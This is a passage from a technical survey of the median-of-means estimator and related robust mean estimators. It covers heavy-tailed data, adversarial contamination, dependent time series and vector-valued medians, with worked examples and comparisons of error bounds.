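σ√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 2 log(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,120 and δ = 0.1% this is 0.117σ, which is almost the same as the guarantee for the average of normal data. The best guarantee for the median-of-means at the same n and δ, from the exact binomial calculation, was 0.29σ.

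The drawback is that setting the scale requires knowing δ and σ. An upper bound on σ can be used instead, but it then replaces σ in the guarantee too. Fixing the scale at √(2/(nσ²)) removes the need for δ, but makes the error grow in proportion to log(1/δ) instead of its square root. When the kurtosis (the expected value of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴) has a known bound, Catoni first estimates the variance from the data and recovers the constant √2 for large samples.

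### The trimmed mean

With X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎ as the sorted data and k points dropped at each end, *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (2025) defines the trimmed mean as

(X₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + X₍ₙ₋ₖ₎)/(n − 2k).

Minsker and Strawn are right that trimming causes bias if k is a fixed percentage of the data. For exponential data with mean 1, dropping 5% at each end gives an estimate that converges to 0.888. Dropping far fewer points, with k proportional to log(1/δ), fixes this. When values are measured from μ, a fraction q of the probability contributes at most σ√q to the mean, so removing a fraction of order log(1/δ)/n causes a bias of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n). This is no worse than the error that is unavoidable with any estimator.

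Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) proved in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* that, with such a k, the trimmed mean is sub-Gaussian for every distribution with finite variance. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they also found that its probability of a large error closely matches that of a normal distribution, even at failure probabilities as small as e^(−n^c) for some c > 0. The user needs to know δ but not σ. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) notes that the trimmed mean, like the median-of-means, is also optimal in order when the variance is infinite.

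Lugosi and Mendelson study a variant of the trimmed mean that is easier to analyse. It uses half of the data to find a lower and an upper cut-off, replaces any value in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, and then averages that half. With n data points in each half, the error is at most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n). The constant is large, but it comes from a short proof and is a poor guide to the trimmed mean's actual accuracy.

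### Lee and Valiant's estimator

Is the constant √2 possible with finite variance and no knowledge of σ? Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, found an estimator that achieves it. It uses the median-of-means as a first guess:

1. Compute the median-of-means κ with about log(1/δ) blocks.
2. Give each data point a discard weight wᵢ = min(b(xᵢ − κ)², 1), and choose b so that the weights add up to (1/3) log(1/δ).
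3. Return κ + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − κ)(1 − wᵢ).

Step 3 takes the plain average after replacing a fraction wᵢ of each data point with κ. This fraction grows with the point's squared distance from κ.

Consider the insurer's 15 claims with the typing error again. For δ = 1% there are five blocks, κ is 7 and the weights must add up to 1.54. The mistyped claim gets a weight of 1 and disappears. The other 14 claims share the remaining 0.54, with at most 0.17 for any one of them. The estimate is 5.7, compared with 7 for the median-of-means, 6.1 for the trimmed mean and a true mean of 6. (Fifteen points are far too few for the theorem to apply, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

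The 1/3 comes from rare events. A Poisson distribution with mean λ is slightly skewed to the right, so the range of plausible totals at confidence 1 − δ is centred at about λ + (1/3) log(1/δ). The best estimate of λ is therefore the observed total minus (1/3) log(1/δ), which means the estimate has to depend on δ. The correction is 2.3 events when δ is 0.1% and 4.6 when δ is one in a million.

The error is at most σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), up to a factor that tends to 1 as δ and log(1/δ)/n go to zero. Minsker objects that the constant is optimal only for very small δ, while users often care most about moderate confidence levels.

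### Improving the median-of-means itself

Part of the median-of-means' inefficiency comes from using only one split of the data. Minsker avoids this by averaging each subset of m data points and taking the median of these averages. With m = 2, this is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, known since 1963. If m grows with n at a suitable rate, the variance falls from πσ²/(2n) to σ²/n, so the 57% penalty disappears in large samples. The high-confidence constant also falls to √2 for distributions with a sufficiently regular density and a finite moment of order above about 2.62.

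The obvious problem is computation, since there are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 data points out of 1,000. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) reduces this number by cutting the data into small pieces and forming blocks from every combination of l pieces. This version also needs weaker assumptions, because a finite moment of any order above 2 is enough, with no condition on the density. Calculating it exactly still takes too much computation, but the median can be taken over randomly chosen combinations instead. If there are many more of these combinations than K, the estimate has the same distribution in the large-sample limit. The paper leaves open whether this shortcut keeps the sharp guarantee at high confidence.

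Another approach is to fix the error and look for the estimator with the smallest failure probability. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) derives such estimators and recovers the best high-confidence constant for distributions with bounded variance.

The table lists the constant L in an error of about Lσ√(log(1/δ)/n) for small δ:

| Estimator | L | The user must know | Assumption |
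|---|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means, basic theorem | 5.7 | δ | Finite variance |
| Median-of-means, many large blocks | √π ≈ 1.77 | Nothing further | Finite variance, with a range of δ that depends on the distribution |
| Catoni | √2 | δ and a bound on σ | Finite variance |
| Trimmed mean | Near √2 under slightly stronger assumptions | δ | Finite variance for a sub-Gaussian bound |
| Lee and Valiant | √2 | δ | Finite variance |
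| Minsker, all subsets | √2 | Nothing further | Moment above 2.62, regular density |
| Minsker, combined pieces | √2 | Nothing further | Moment above 2 |

Other estimators can do better, but only by a constant factor. Reducing the constant from √π to √2 saves about 36% of the data, which matters if each data point is an expensive experiment. But the median-of-means is simple, runs in parallel, and can be computed without an estimate of σ. It is also a natural first step for more accurate methods, such as Lee and Valiant's estimator.

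### Choosing K in practice

If only finite variance can be assumed, K should be proportional to log(1/δ). The published multiples differ, and Diakonikolas, for instance, uses K = ⌈4.5 ln(1/δ)⌉. The smaller K = ⌈log(1/δ)⌉ of Devroye and colleagues is a sensible default for clean data, since the exact binomial calculation gives it a better guarantee and its larger blocks keep the offset small.

If a finite third moment is plausible, any K up to about √n adds little error, and a K near √n is the better choice when the same estimate has to serve several confidence levels. By the approximation above, the offset is about γK/(7.5√n) times the random error, or about a quarter of it for exponential data with K = √n. Strongly skewed data need fewer blocks. Estimating γ from a heavy-tailed sample is unreliable, but one can compute the median-of-means estimate for several values of K and see whether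 it drifts steadily in one direction. Outliers require more blocks, because K has to be more than twice their number.

*Lepski's method* chooses K from the data. Devroye and colleagues use it to turn confidence intervals into a single estimator. For the median-of-means, it goes like this:

1. For each failure probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to a chosen minimum, compute the median-of-means with the K for that level and put an interval of ±2σ√(K/n) around it.
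2. Start with the widest interval, which has the most blocks, and add narrower ones in order as long as all of them share at least one point.
3. Return the midpoint of the shared part.

For any δ in the range, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals from about that level upwards contain μ, because their failure probabilities form a geometric series. These intervals then share a point, so the procedure reaches at least that level. The estimate and μ then both lie in the interval for δ, so they differ by at most its length. Using the full length instead of half of it makes the bound larger by a factor of 2, and the spacing between levels adds another factor of about 1.5. Constructing the intervals also requires knowing σ, at least up to a constant factor, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

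Catoni applies the same method when the variance is unknown, fixing δ and building one interval for each guess of σ. About 190 guesses spaced 5% apart cover every σ from 1/100 to 100 times a reference value. With n = 500, his bound stays moderate even at a failure probability of one in a billion, while the average's worst-case error grows sharply at confidence levels above 99%. The method gives a good estimate but no error bar, because the bound still depends on the unknown σ.

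An error bar requires an estimate of σ, and a heavy-tailed sample may not provide a good one. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) also uses median-of-means to estimate the variance. It computes the variance around a preliminary estimate of the mean in each of K blocks, with K proportional to log(1/δ), and takes the median. For the class of distributions it studies, which must meet a stronger condition than finite variance, no other variance estimator does better by more than a constant factor.

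Liu and Roberts still consider the plain average a "natural and competitive" choice for light-tailed data without outliers. When the target is a mean and the noise has heavy tails but finite variance, they recommend the median-of-means, or a trimmed mean if its bias can be kept small.

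## How many corrupted data points can it withstand?

The median-of-means (MoM) estimator can withstand outliers as long as they number fewer than half the blocks, so in principle it can tolerate just under half of the data being corrupted. But tolerating more outliers requires more blocks, which makes the blocks smaller and the estimate less accurate.

Genuine extreme values and corrupted points affect the error differently, although some papers, including *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019), use "outlier" for both. As the sample size n grows, the share of genuine extremes in the sample approaches their share in the underlying distribution, and the error shrinks towards zero. If corrupted points make up a fixed fraction ε of the data, the error stays above a minimum level however large n becomes.

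### Random and adversarial contamination

In Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from the distribution of interest P with probability 1 − ε, and from another distribution Q with probability ε. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) writes this as the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Q can be any distribution, but the outliers don't depend on the rest of the sample. Random typing errors in insurance claims fit this model.

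Adversarial contamination is worse because an adversary who knows the estimator can inspect the whole sample and then replace up to εn points of their choice. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas point out that such an adversary also chooses which genuine points disappear. For instance, a fraudster who wants claims to look small could delete the largest 2% of them. The remaining claims are genuine but are no longer an independent sample from P.

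### Counting the spoiled blocks

A block is *spoiled* if it contains at least one replaced point. As before, a block is *bad* if its mean before any replacement differs from μ by more than a chosen margin.

1. Each replaced point lies in only one block, so εn replaced points spoil at most εn blocks.
2. The mean of an unspoiled block has not changed. If the median misses μ by more than the margin, at least half of the blocks must therefore be spoiled or bad.
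3. A failure therefore needs at least K/2 − εn bad blocks.

The number of bad blocks depends only on the original draws, so the adversary cannot influence it. If each block is bad with probability at most p, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of failure by

exp(−2K(1/2 − p − εn/K)²),

provided that p + εn/K is below 1/2. With ε = 0 and p = 1/4, this is the exp(−K/8) of the basic theorem.

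Suppose that 20 of 1,000 data points are outliers. With 40 blocks, they can corrupt exactly half, which leaves no guarantee. With 41 blocks, at least 21 are clean, but that is hardly better. If the outliers are all huge and lie in separate blocks, the median is the 21st smallest block mean, which is the largest of the clean ones, so one clean block with an unusually high mean is enough to ruin the estimate.

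| Blocks K | Block size m | Bad blocks it can afford | Error guaranteed with 99% probability | Typical shift on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 24 or 25 | 0 | 13σ | 0.38σ |
| 50 | 20 | 4 | 1.4σ | 0.21σ |
| 100 | 10 | 29 | 0.71σ | 0.10σ |
| 200 | 5 | 79 | 0.79σ | 0.06σ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 479 | 1.5σ | 0.03σ |

The error bound combines Chebyshev's inequality for each block with the exact binomial calculation, and it holds for every distribution with finite variance. It is smallest with around 100 blocks, five times the number of outliers. On clean data, five blocks of 200 would give a bound of 0.22σ, but three outliers could move that estimate anywhere. Protecting against 20 outliers in 1,000 points therefore roughly triples the error bound.

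The last column gives the typical shift when the data are normal and 20 huge outliers lie in 20 separate blocks. The shift keeps falling as K grows because normal data are symmetric. On skewed data, the offset from using small blocks would eventually outweigh this gain.

Splitting the data at random after the corruption helps a little, because some outliers then fall in the same block. A block of m points stays clean with probability about (1 − ε)^m, so most blocks should be clean if m is below 0.69/ε, compared with 0.5/ε in the worst case. In the example, this lowers the minimum from 41 blocks to about 30.

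### The price: an error of order σ√ε

Since K must exceed 2εn, each block has fewer than 1/(2ε) points, however large the sample. If 1% of the points are outliers, each block has fewer than 50 points, so its mean has a standard deviation of at least 0.14σ.

To turn this into an error bound, let p = 1/4 and choose K as the larger of 8εn and 32 log(1/δ), rounded up. At most one block in eight is then spoiled, the bracket in the bound above is at least 1/8, and the failure probability is at most exp(−K/32) ≤ δ. The margin 2σ/√m is, apart from rounding, the larger of

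5.7σ√ε and 11.3σ√(log(1/δ)/n).

With ε = δ = 1%, the two are equal at about 1,800 data points. Beyond that, the guarantee stays at 0.57σ no matter how much data is added.

This short derivation needs K ≤ n, so it covers only ε up to 1/8. De Juan and Mazuelas prove a bound of the same order for ε up to 0.4. Their constant is about 135 at best, so the bound shows how the error grows but is too loose to use as an error bar. They also cover infinite variance. If only the moment of order 1 + α is finite, the error floor has order ε^(α/(1+α)). At ε = 1%, this is 0.22 for α = 1/2, compared with 0.10 for finite variance. The tolerated fraction stays at 0.4 however heavy the tails are, whereas the proven tolerance of Catoni's estimator falls to 0.16 at α = 0.1.

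The user rarely knows ε. An upper bound is enough, though it makes the blocks smaller than necessary. *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers* (Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2022) uses Lepski's method to choose the number of blocks from the data, in a median-of-means method for recovering the shape of a cloud of points.

### Why no estimator can avoid it

Suppose that 99% of a very large sample are 0 and 1% are 10. If the 10s are genuine, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the 10s are corrupted and every genuine point is 0, the mean is 0. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimator is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. In general, a genuine value of σ/√ε that occurs with probability ε adds σ√ε to the mean, and no estimator can distinguish such values from corrupted ones.

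That example needs only random contamination, but Lugosi and Mendelson use an adversary. In their example, each genuine data point is σ/√ε or −σ/√ε with probability ε/2 each, and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0. The adversary changes every positive value to 0, which takes only about half of the εn allowed replacements. The altered data look exactly like an untouched sample from a distribution with mean −σ√ε/2, so data cleaning would find nothing to remove.

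### Lighter tails and the trimmed mean

In both examples, a fraction ε of the probability contributes about σ√ε to the mean. Lighter tails contribute less. For example, the largest 1% of a normal distribution contributes only 0.027σ. An estimator designed for light tails can therefore have a lower error floor.

The trimmed mean achieves this without any adjustment. It removes outliers beyond its cut-offs, and those that remain lie among the genuine data. With finite variance, the cut-offs are at most about σ/√ε from μ, so the remaining outliers shift the average by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. On normal data, the cut-offs are about σ√(2 log(1/ε)) from μ, and the shift falls to order εσ√(log(1/ε)).

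Oliveira and colleagues trim ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉ points at each end. In the example above, this is 26 points at each end for δ = 1%. They prove that the error then has the best possible order for whichever moments are finite, even when the variance is infinite. Like the median-of-means, this version needs a value or upper bound for ε.

The median-of-means has to be retuned instead. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that with K proportional to εn, an adversary can cause an error of order σ√ε on any distribution with a finite third moment, including the normal. Smaller blocks reduce the adversary's effect. With m points per block, spoiling εn of the K blocks moves the median past a fraction of about εm of the block means, which shifts it by about εm × σ/√m = εσ√m. But the offset from skewness is of order σ/m, so it grows as blocks shrink. The two errors are equal when m is about ε^(−2/3), or 22 points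 for ε = 1%, and the total error is then of order σε^(2/3). No other choice of K improves this order for all distributions with exponentially decaying tails.

For symmetric distributions the offset disappears, and blocks of a small fixed size give an error of order σε under a mild condition on the distribution near its median. The table compares the orders in units of σ, with their values at ε = 1% and constants left out:

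| Distribution | Best possible | Median-of-means, suitable K | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε (0.10) | √ε (0.10) | √ε (0.10) |
| Tails no heavier than normal | ε√(log(1/ε)) (0.021) | ε^(2/3) (0.046) | ε√(log(1/ε)) (0.021) |
| Normal | ε (0.010) | ε (0.010) | ε√(log(1/ε)) (0.021) |

The trimmed mean looks like the better default for estimating a single mean from data of unknown shape. The median-of-means is more attractive when the data are symmetric or already split into blocks, for example across separate machines that may fail.

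### Bounds for learning with outliers

Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, assume that a fixed number of points are arbitrary outliers and the rest are independent draws. This is Huber's model once the number of outliers is known. Their error bound for a single mean is σ√((1 + log(1/δ))/n) times a factor that grows like (1 − 2ε)^(−3/2), where ε is the fraction of outliers. The bound is therefore finite for any ε below 1/2. An earlier analysis by Lerasle and colleagues allowed at most 25% outliers.

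This formula is consistent with the floor even though it contains no √ε. It holds only when log(1/δ) is at least of order εn, so the bound is still at least of order √ε. For example, with 20 outliers among 1,000 points and one of the paper's suggested rules for K, the bound covers only failure probabilities below about one in a hundred million.

The paper's learning result concerns *pairwise* problems such as ranking, where a model predicts which of two items someone prefers. The method averages the loss over all pairs within each block and chooses the model with the lowest median. The theorem assumes that:

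- fewer than half of the data points are outliers,
- the loss on genuine data is at most M (on outliers it can be anything), and
- the class of models has a finite VC dimension V, a measure of how many different patterns of yes-or-no answers the models can produce.

The chosen model's expected loss then exceeds the best in the class by at most

8√2 MΓ√((V(1 + log n) + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Γ grows like 1/√(1 − 2ε). But δ must again be tiny, at most about e^(−4K), with K above 2εn. Substituting this limit shows that the bound is at least 64M√ε, even for the best K. No model's expected loss is above M, so the bound is informative only if fewer than one data point in 4,096 is an outlier. The tolerance of "up to half" is therefore a statement about where the formula is finite, and says little about accuracy at, say, 10%.

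Laforgue and colleagues also bound the expected error in estimating a single mean when the share of outliers falls as the sample grows. With √n outliers and genuine data whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, their bound shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4). The ε^(2/3) result of de Juan and Mazuelas gives a faster rate of n^(−1/3), with high probability, by using about n^(2/3) blocks instead of √n, although Laforgue and colleagues call their own rate optimal.

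Later work estimates many means at once. *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) gives a procedure for estimating the means of a whole class of functions after an adversary has changed part of the sample. *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (2023) instead trims the values of each function separately.

For functions with values between 0 and B, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a median-of-means bound in which contamination adds an error of only order εB. The blocks can contain outliers. After a random split, a typical block of m points has about εm of them, and most blocks have at most ten times as many, which moves their means by at most 10εB. However, changing εn values within this range moves the plain average by at most εB, so the protection here comes from the bounded values, not the median.

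### Consecutive blocks of a time series

The proof so far assumes that the genuine data points are independent. Successive sensor readings or daily financial returns usually aren't, and this affects both halves of the proof. First, each block mean is less accurate. If neighbouring readings have correlation 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the mean of a long block has about 19 times the variance it would have with independent readings. Second, whether one block is bad now depends on the others, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

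Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, use consecutive stretches of the series as blocks, so blocks far apart in the list are also far apart in time. They measure dependence with the *mixing coefficient* a(k), the largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) when event A depends only on the series up to some time and event B only on the series from k steps later onwards. The coefficient is 0 for independent data, and a series is *α-mixing* if a(k) tends to 0 as k grows.

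Their theorem requires identically distributed data with a finite moment of some order above 1, and an a(k) that falls at least as fast as some power of k. As before, p bounds the probability that a block is bad. If s blocks are spoiled and D = 1/2 − p − s/K is positive, the median-of-means fails with probability at most

4 exp(−(DK/(7q)) log(1 + 2DK/(7(K + q)))) + (28/D) a(qm)

for any whole number q from 2 to 2DK/7. This replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one by Rio. A larger q puts more distance between the blocks that the proof treats as nearly independent, which shrinks the second term, but it leaves fewer such blocks and so weakens the first.

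For a fixed margin and a fixed, sufficiently large block size, the failure probability falls like κ^√n for some κ below 1 if a(k) decays exponentially. If a(k) decays like k^(−b) with b > 1, the failure probability falls only like (log n/n)^b. With independent data, it falls exponentially in n.

Because of its constants, the bound requires many blocks. With p = 1/4 and no spoiled blocks, the first term alone falls to 1% only with nearly 5,000 blocks, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 37 for independent data. The paper also gives a simpler bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which requires between 400 and 1,200 blocks if dependence is negligible beyond the length of one block. Users also rarely know the mixing coefficients and have to rely on decay rates proved for particular models, so they cannot calculate a safe block size from the data alone.

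Consecutive blocks do have an advantage when errors come in bursts, because the theorem's guarantee depends on the number of spoiled blocks, not the number of outliers. A sensor fault lasting 100 readings can affect at most three consecutive blocks of 50, while a random split could scatter those readings over 100 blocks. Lovas and Tukora checked the counting argument and the extension to spoiled blocks in the proof-checking language Lean, taking Rio's inequality as given.

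### What the guarantee does not cover

If outliers reach half of the blocks, the median can be anything.

A systematic error affects every block. If a scale adds two grams to each reading, all the block means are two grams too high, and so is their median. If the whole sample comes from the wrong population, such as last year's customers instead of this year's, the estimate may be very accurate for that population's mean rather than the intended one.

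The contamination models also cover only the data used to compute the estimate. Suppose someone trains an image classifier using the median-of-means, and an attacker later alters an image before it reaches the classifier. We can't use the counting argument to tell whether the classifier will label that image correctly, because the attack leaves every training block intact.

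## How does it work for vectors?

A shop that sells 1,000 products may want the mean daily sales of each, which together form a vector with 1,000 entries. As with single numbers, the shop can split its records into K blocks and compute the block means Z₁, …, Z_K. But it can't simply pick the middle one, because vectors have no natural order.

Lugosi and Mendelson list five of the many ways to extend the median to vectors. In one dimension they all reduce to the ordinary median, but in higher dimensions they can differ. Take the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle formed by the three points. The point with the smallest total distance to all three is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). To choose between these medians, we need to know what error each can guarantee and how long it takes to compute.

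### The target

The usual measure of error is the Euclidean distance between the estimate and μ, written ‖μ̂ − μ‖. The *covariance matrix* Σ takes over the role of the variance. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means. Two numbers computed from Σ matter here:

- The trace Tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates. It equals the expected squared distance of a data point from μ.
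- The largest eigenvalue λmax is the largest variance that the data have along any single direction.

For normal data, the average of n vectors has an error of at most

√(Tr Σ/n) + √(2λmax log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. An estimator for vectors counts as sub-Gaussian if it achieves this for every distribution with a finite covariance matrix, up to constant factors.

The term √(Tr Σ/n) is the typical error. It grows with the dimension because every coordinate contributes a little, even when none is unusually far off. The term with log(1/δ) grows as we require more confidence, and it depends only on the direction with the largest variance.

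Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, so that every coordinate has variance 1 and none are correlated, and let d = 1,000. The bound is then 35.3/√n at δ = 0.001 and 36.9/√n at δ = 0.000001, so the extra confidence requires about 9% more data for the same error bound. If log(1/δ) multiplied Tr Σ instead of λmax, the same increase in confidence would require twice as much data. This advantage shrinks when most of the variance is in one direction, because Tr Σ is then close to λmax.

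With heavy tails, the average again has only Chebyshev's guarantee, √(Tr Σ/(nδ)). In the example, that is 1,000/√n at δ = 0.001.

### One coordinate at a time

The obvious approach is to compute a separate median-of-means for each coordinate. For all d coordinates to be accurate at once with probability 1 − δ, each may fail with probability δ/d, so the basic theorem requires K = ⌈8 log(d/δ)⌉ blocks. Adding up the squared errors gives a total error of at most

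√(32 Tr Σ log(d/δ)/n),

apart from rounding. The computation takes little longer than averaging. But the bound misses the target in two ways: the dimension appears inside the logarithm, and the logarithm multiplies Tr Σ.

A better proof would not remove the second problem. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under ℓ_p Norms* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any number of blocks, there is a distribution with identity covariance on which the coordinate-wise estimate has an error of at least order √(d log(1/δ)/(n log log(1/δ))) with probability above δ.

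### The smallest ball

Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that the logarithm no longer contains the dimension if the median is instead defined as the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the block means.

1. The expected squared distance of a block mean from μ is Tr Σ/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block mean therefore lies within r = 2√(Tr Σ/m) of μ with probability at least 3/4.
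2. With K = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉ blocks, more than half of the block means lie within r of μ with probability at least 1 − δ, as in one dimension.
3. The ball of radius r around μ then contains more than half of the block means, so the smallest such ball has radius at most r.
4. Two sets that each contain more than half of the block means must share one. That block mean is within r of μ and within r of μ̂, so μ̂ is within 2r of μ.

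The error is at most 4√(Tr Σ (8 log(1/δ) + 1)/n) in any dimension. The argument uses only distances, but finding the smallest ball is a hard computational problem.

A faster rule considers only the block means as possible centres. For each one, it finds the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of the block means, then returns the block mean with the smallest radius. This takes about K²/2 distance calculations and raises the error bound from 2r to 3r. The rule is a version of an old idea of Nemirovsky and Yudin, discussed by Hsu and Sabato, that no longer requires r to be known in advance.

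### The geometric median

The *geometric median* of the block means is the point with the smallest sum of distances to them. If the distances were squared, this point would be their average. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved that the geometric median turns a collection of mostly good estimates into one that is very probably good. Lugosi and Mendelson credit Hsu and Sabato with the same proposal, but according to Minsker, Hsu and Sabato used the selection rule above.

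By Minsker's key lemma, if at least a fraction 1 − α of the block means lie within a distance r of μ, for some α < 1/2, then the geometric median of all the block means lies within Cr of μ, where C = (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

To see why, suppose the geometric median were farther than Cr from μ. From there, the good block means would all lie in a narrow cone around the direction of μ. A small step towards μ would shorten the distance to each good block mean by more than α/(1 − α) times the length of the step, and lengthen the distance to each bad one by at most the length of the step. With a fraction 1 − α of good block means and α of bad ones, the total distance would fall. This is impossible, because the geometric median is the point where the total distance is smallest.

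Minsker takes α = 7/18, so that C is about 1.3, and lets each block fail with probability 10%. This leads to about 3.5 log(1/δ) blocks, or 25 at δ = 0.001, and an error of at most

11√(Tr Σ log(1.4/δ)/n).

For large samples the 11 falls to 7.6, compared with 13.2 for the selection rule. The geometric median is also easy to compute, since the sum of distances it minimizes is convex. Hopkins (2018), in *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time*, cites an algorithm that takes time Kd up to logarithmic factors.

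The bound contains Tr Σ, which the user rarely knows. As with the variance in one dimension, Minsker estimates it within each block and takes the median T of the K results. With probability at least 1 − δ, Tr Σ is at most 2T. This guarantee requires a finite fourth moment and a sample that is large enough relative to that moment. At δ = 0.001, the sample must have at least 2,580 points.

The lemma holds in much more general spaces than those of ordinary vectors, with C = 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α). The 2024 paper *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* applies it to data with infinite variance and shows that the error of the geometric median-of-means then shrinks with n and δ at the same rate as in one dimension.

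Still, log(1/δ) multiplies Tr Σ. Hopkins attributes this to requiring block means to be close to μ in every direction at once. In the example with d = 1,000, using 56 blocks puts each block mean at a typical distance of 237/√n from μ, but its standard deviation along any one direction chosen in advance is only 7.5/√n. A better median would have to use this smaller spread along individual directions.

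### The tournament

Lugosi and Mendelson found a sub-Gaussian mean estimator for vectors in *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017). Their later paper *Near-optimal mean estimators with respect to general norms* (2018) describes it as the first truly sub-Gaussian estimator for the Euclidean norm.

A point a defeats a point b if a is closer than b to more than half of the block means. Ideally we would pick a point that defeats all others, but there may be none. Instead, each point is scored by its distance to the farthest point it does not defeat, and the estimate is the point with the lowest score.

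The error is smaller because a match between μ and a rival b depends on only one direction. A block mean is closer to μ than to b exactly when its projection onto the line through μ and b lies on μ's side of the midpoint. This projection has variance at most λmax/m. If b is at distance r from μ, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that the block mean is closer to b is at most 4λmax/(mr²). With K of order log(1/δ), μ very probably defeats this one rival once r is of order √(λmax log(1/δ)/n).

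But μ has to defeat all distant rivals at once, and there are infinitely many. A covering argument, explained in the next section, extends the result to all of them but adds the term √(Tr Σ/n) to the error bound. Different blocks may favour μ against different rivals, so no single majority of blocks has to be good in every direction.

If μ defeats every rival farther away than r, its own score is at most r, and the winner's score is no higher. Of the two points μ and μ̂, at least one is as close as the other to at least half of the block means. So one of the two scores covers the distance between them, and that distance is at most r. With K = ⌈200 log(2/δ)⌉ blocks, Lugosi and Mendelson prove an error of at most

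max(960√(Tr Σ/n), 240√(λmax log(2/δ)/n)).

This has the target form, with no assumption beyond a finite covariance matrix.

### How the bounds compare

The table uses Σ equal to the identity, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. All errors are in units of 1/√n, and the last column assumes a large sample.

| Estimator | Order of the error bound | Without constants | With published constants |
|---|---|---|---|
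| Average | √(Tr Σ/(nδ)) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coordinate-wise median | √(Tr Σ log(d/δ)/n) | 118 | 526 |
| Smallest ball | √(Tr Σ log(1/δ)/n) | 83 | 949 |
| Geometric median | √(Tr Σ log(1/δ)/n) | 83 | 647 |
| Tournament | √(Tr Σ/n) + √(λmax log(1/δ)/n) | 34 | 30,358 |

The last two columns rank the estimators in nearly opposite orders. With the published constants, the tournament's guarantee is about 30 times worse than the average's, and it is better only when δ is below about one in 920,000. It is better than the geometric median's only when δ is below about e^(−15,900), which requires more than 3 million blocks. Lugosi and Mendelson chose their constants to keep the proof transparent, so 960 is a poor guide to the estimator's real accuracy. But the theorem gives no reason to use the tournament at 99.9% confidence.

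The coordinate-wise median also does better than the order of its error bound suggests. Minsker compared this bound (with 4.4 in place of √32) with his bound for the geometric median. The geometric median's bound is better only from 165 dimensions upward at δ = 0.1 and from 15,806 upward at δ = 0.01. By the same formulas, the crossover at δ = 0.001 is about 1.5 million dimensions.

### From intractable to nearly linear time

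Hopkins gives an equivalent description of the tournament's winner. In each direction, a candidate point's projection lies some distance from the median of the projected block means, and the winner is the point whose largest such distance is smallest. Checking a single candidate by brute force means trying a fine grid of directions, whose size grows exponentially with d. Even someone who already knew μ would have no obvious quick way to verify that it passes. Lugosi and Mendelson thought the estimator, as defined, was probably intractable.

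Hopkins got around this with *semidefinite programming*, a kind of convex optimisation over symmetric matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. To test a point x at distance r, we want to find the direction in which the most block means lie at least r beyond x. The unknowns are the d coordinates of the direction and K yes-or-no variables, one for each block. The semidefinite relaxation replaces products of these unknowns with entries of a matrix and keeps only constraints that a computer can handle efficiently.

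Relaxing the constraints can only raise the maximum, so if the relaxed maximum is small, the solution certifies that no bad direction exists, without a search. Hopkins proved that for x = μ and an r of the target order, the relaxed maximum is at most K/3 with probability at least 1 − δ. A second semidefinite program then finds a point close to every point that has such a certificate. This point differs from the tournament's winner but has the same error bound up to a constant.

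Hopkins's theorem gives a running time of O(nd) + (d log(1/δ))^O(1), and Hopkins did not try to make the exponent small. Lugosi and Mendelson's survey gives a time that is linear in d, which is a stronger bound than the theorem's. In *Fast Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates*, Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett (2019) estimate that the method takes on the order of n²⁴ steps with standard solvers. That is about 10⁷² steps for 1,000 data points, so the method answered a theoretical question but is too slow to use.

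Cherapanamjeri and colleagues made it faster by improving a guess step by step. If the current guess x is far from μ, most block means lie far from x in roughly the direction of μ. A smaller semidefinite program finds such a direction and estimates the distance, and the algorithm moves x a fraction of the way. It starts from a median-of-means estimate and takes a number of steps proportional to log d.

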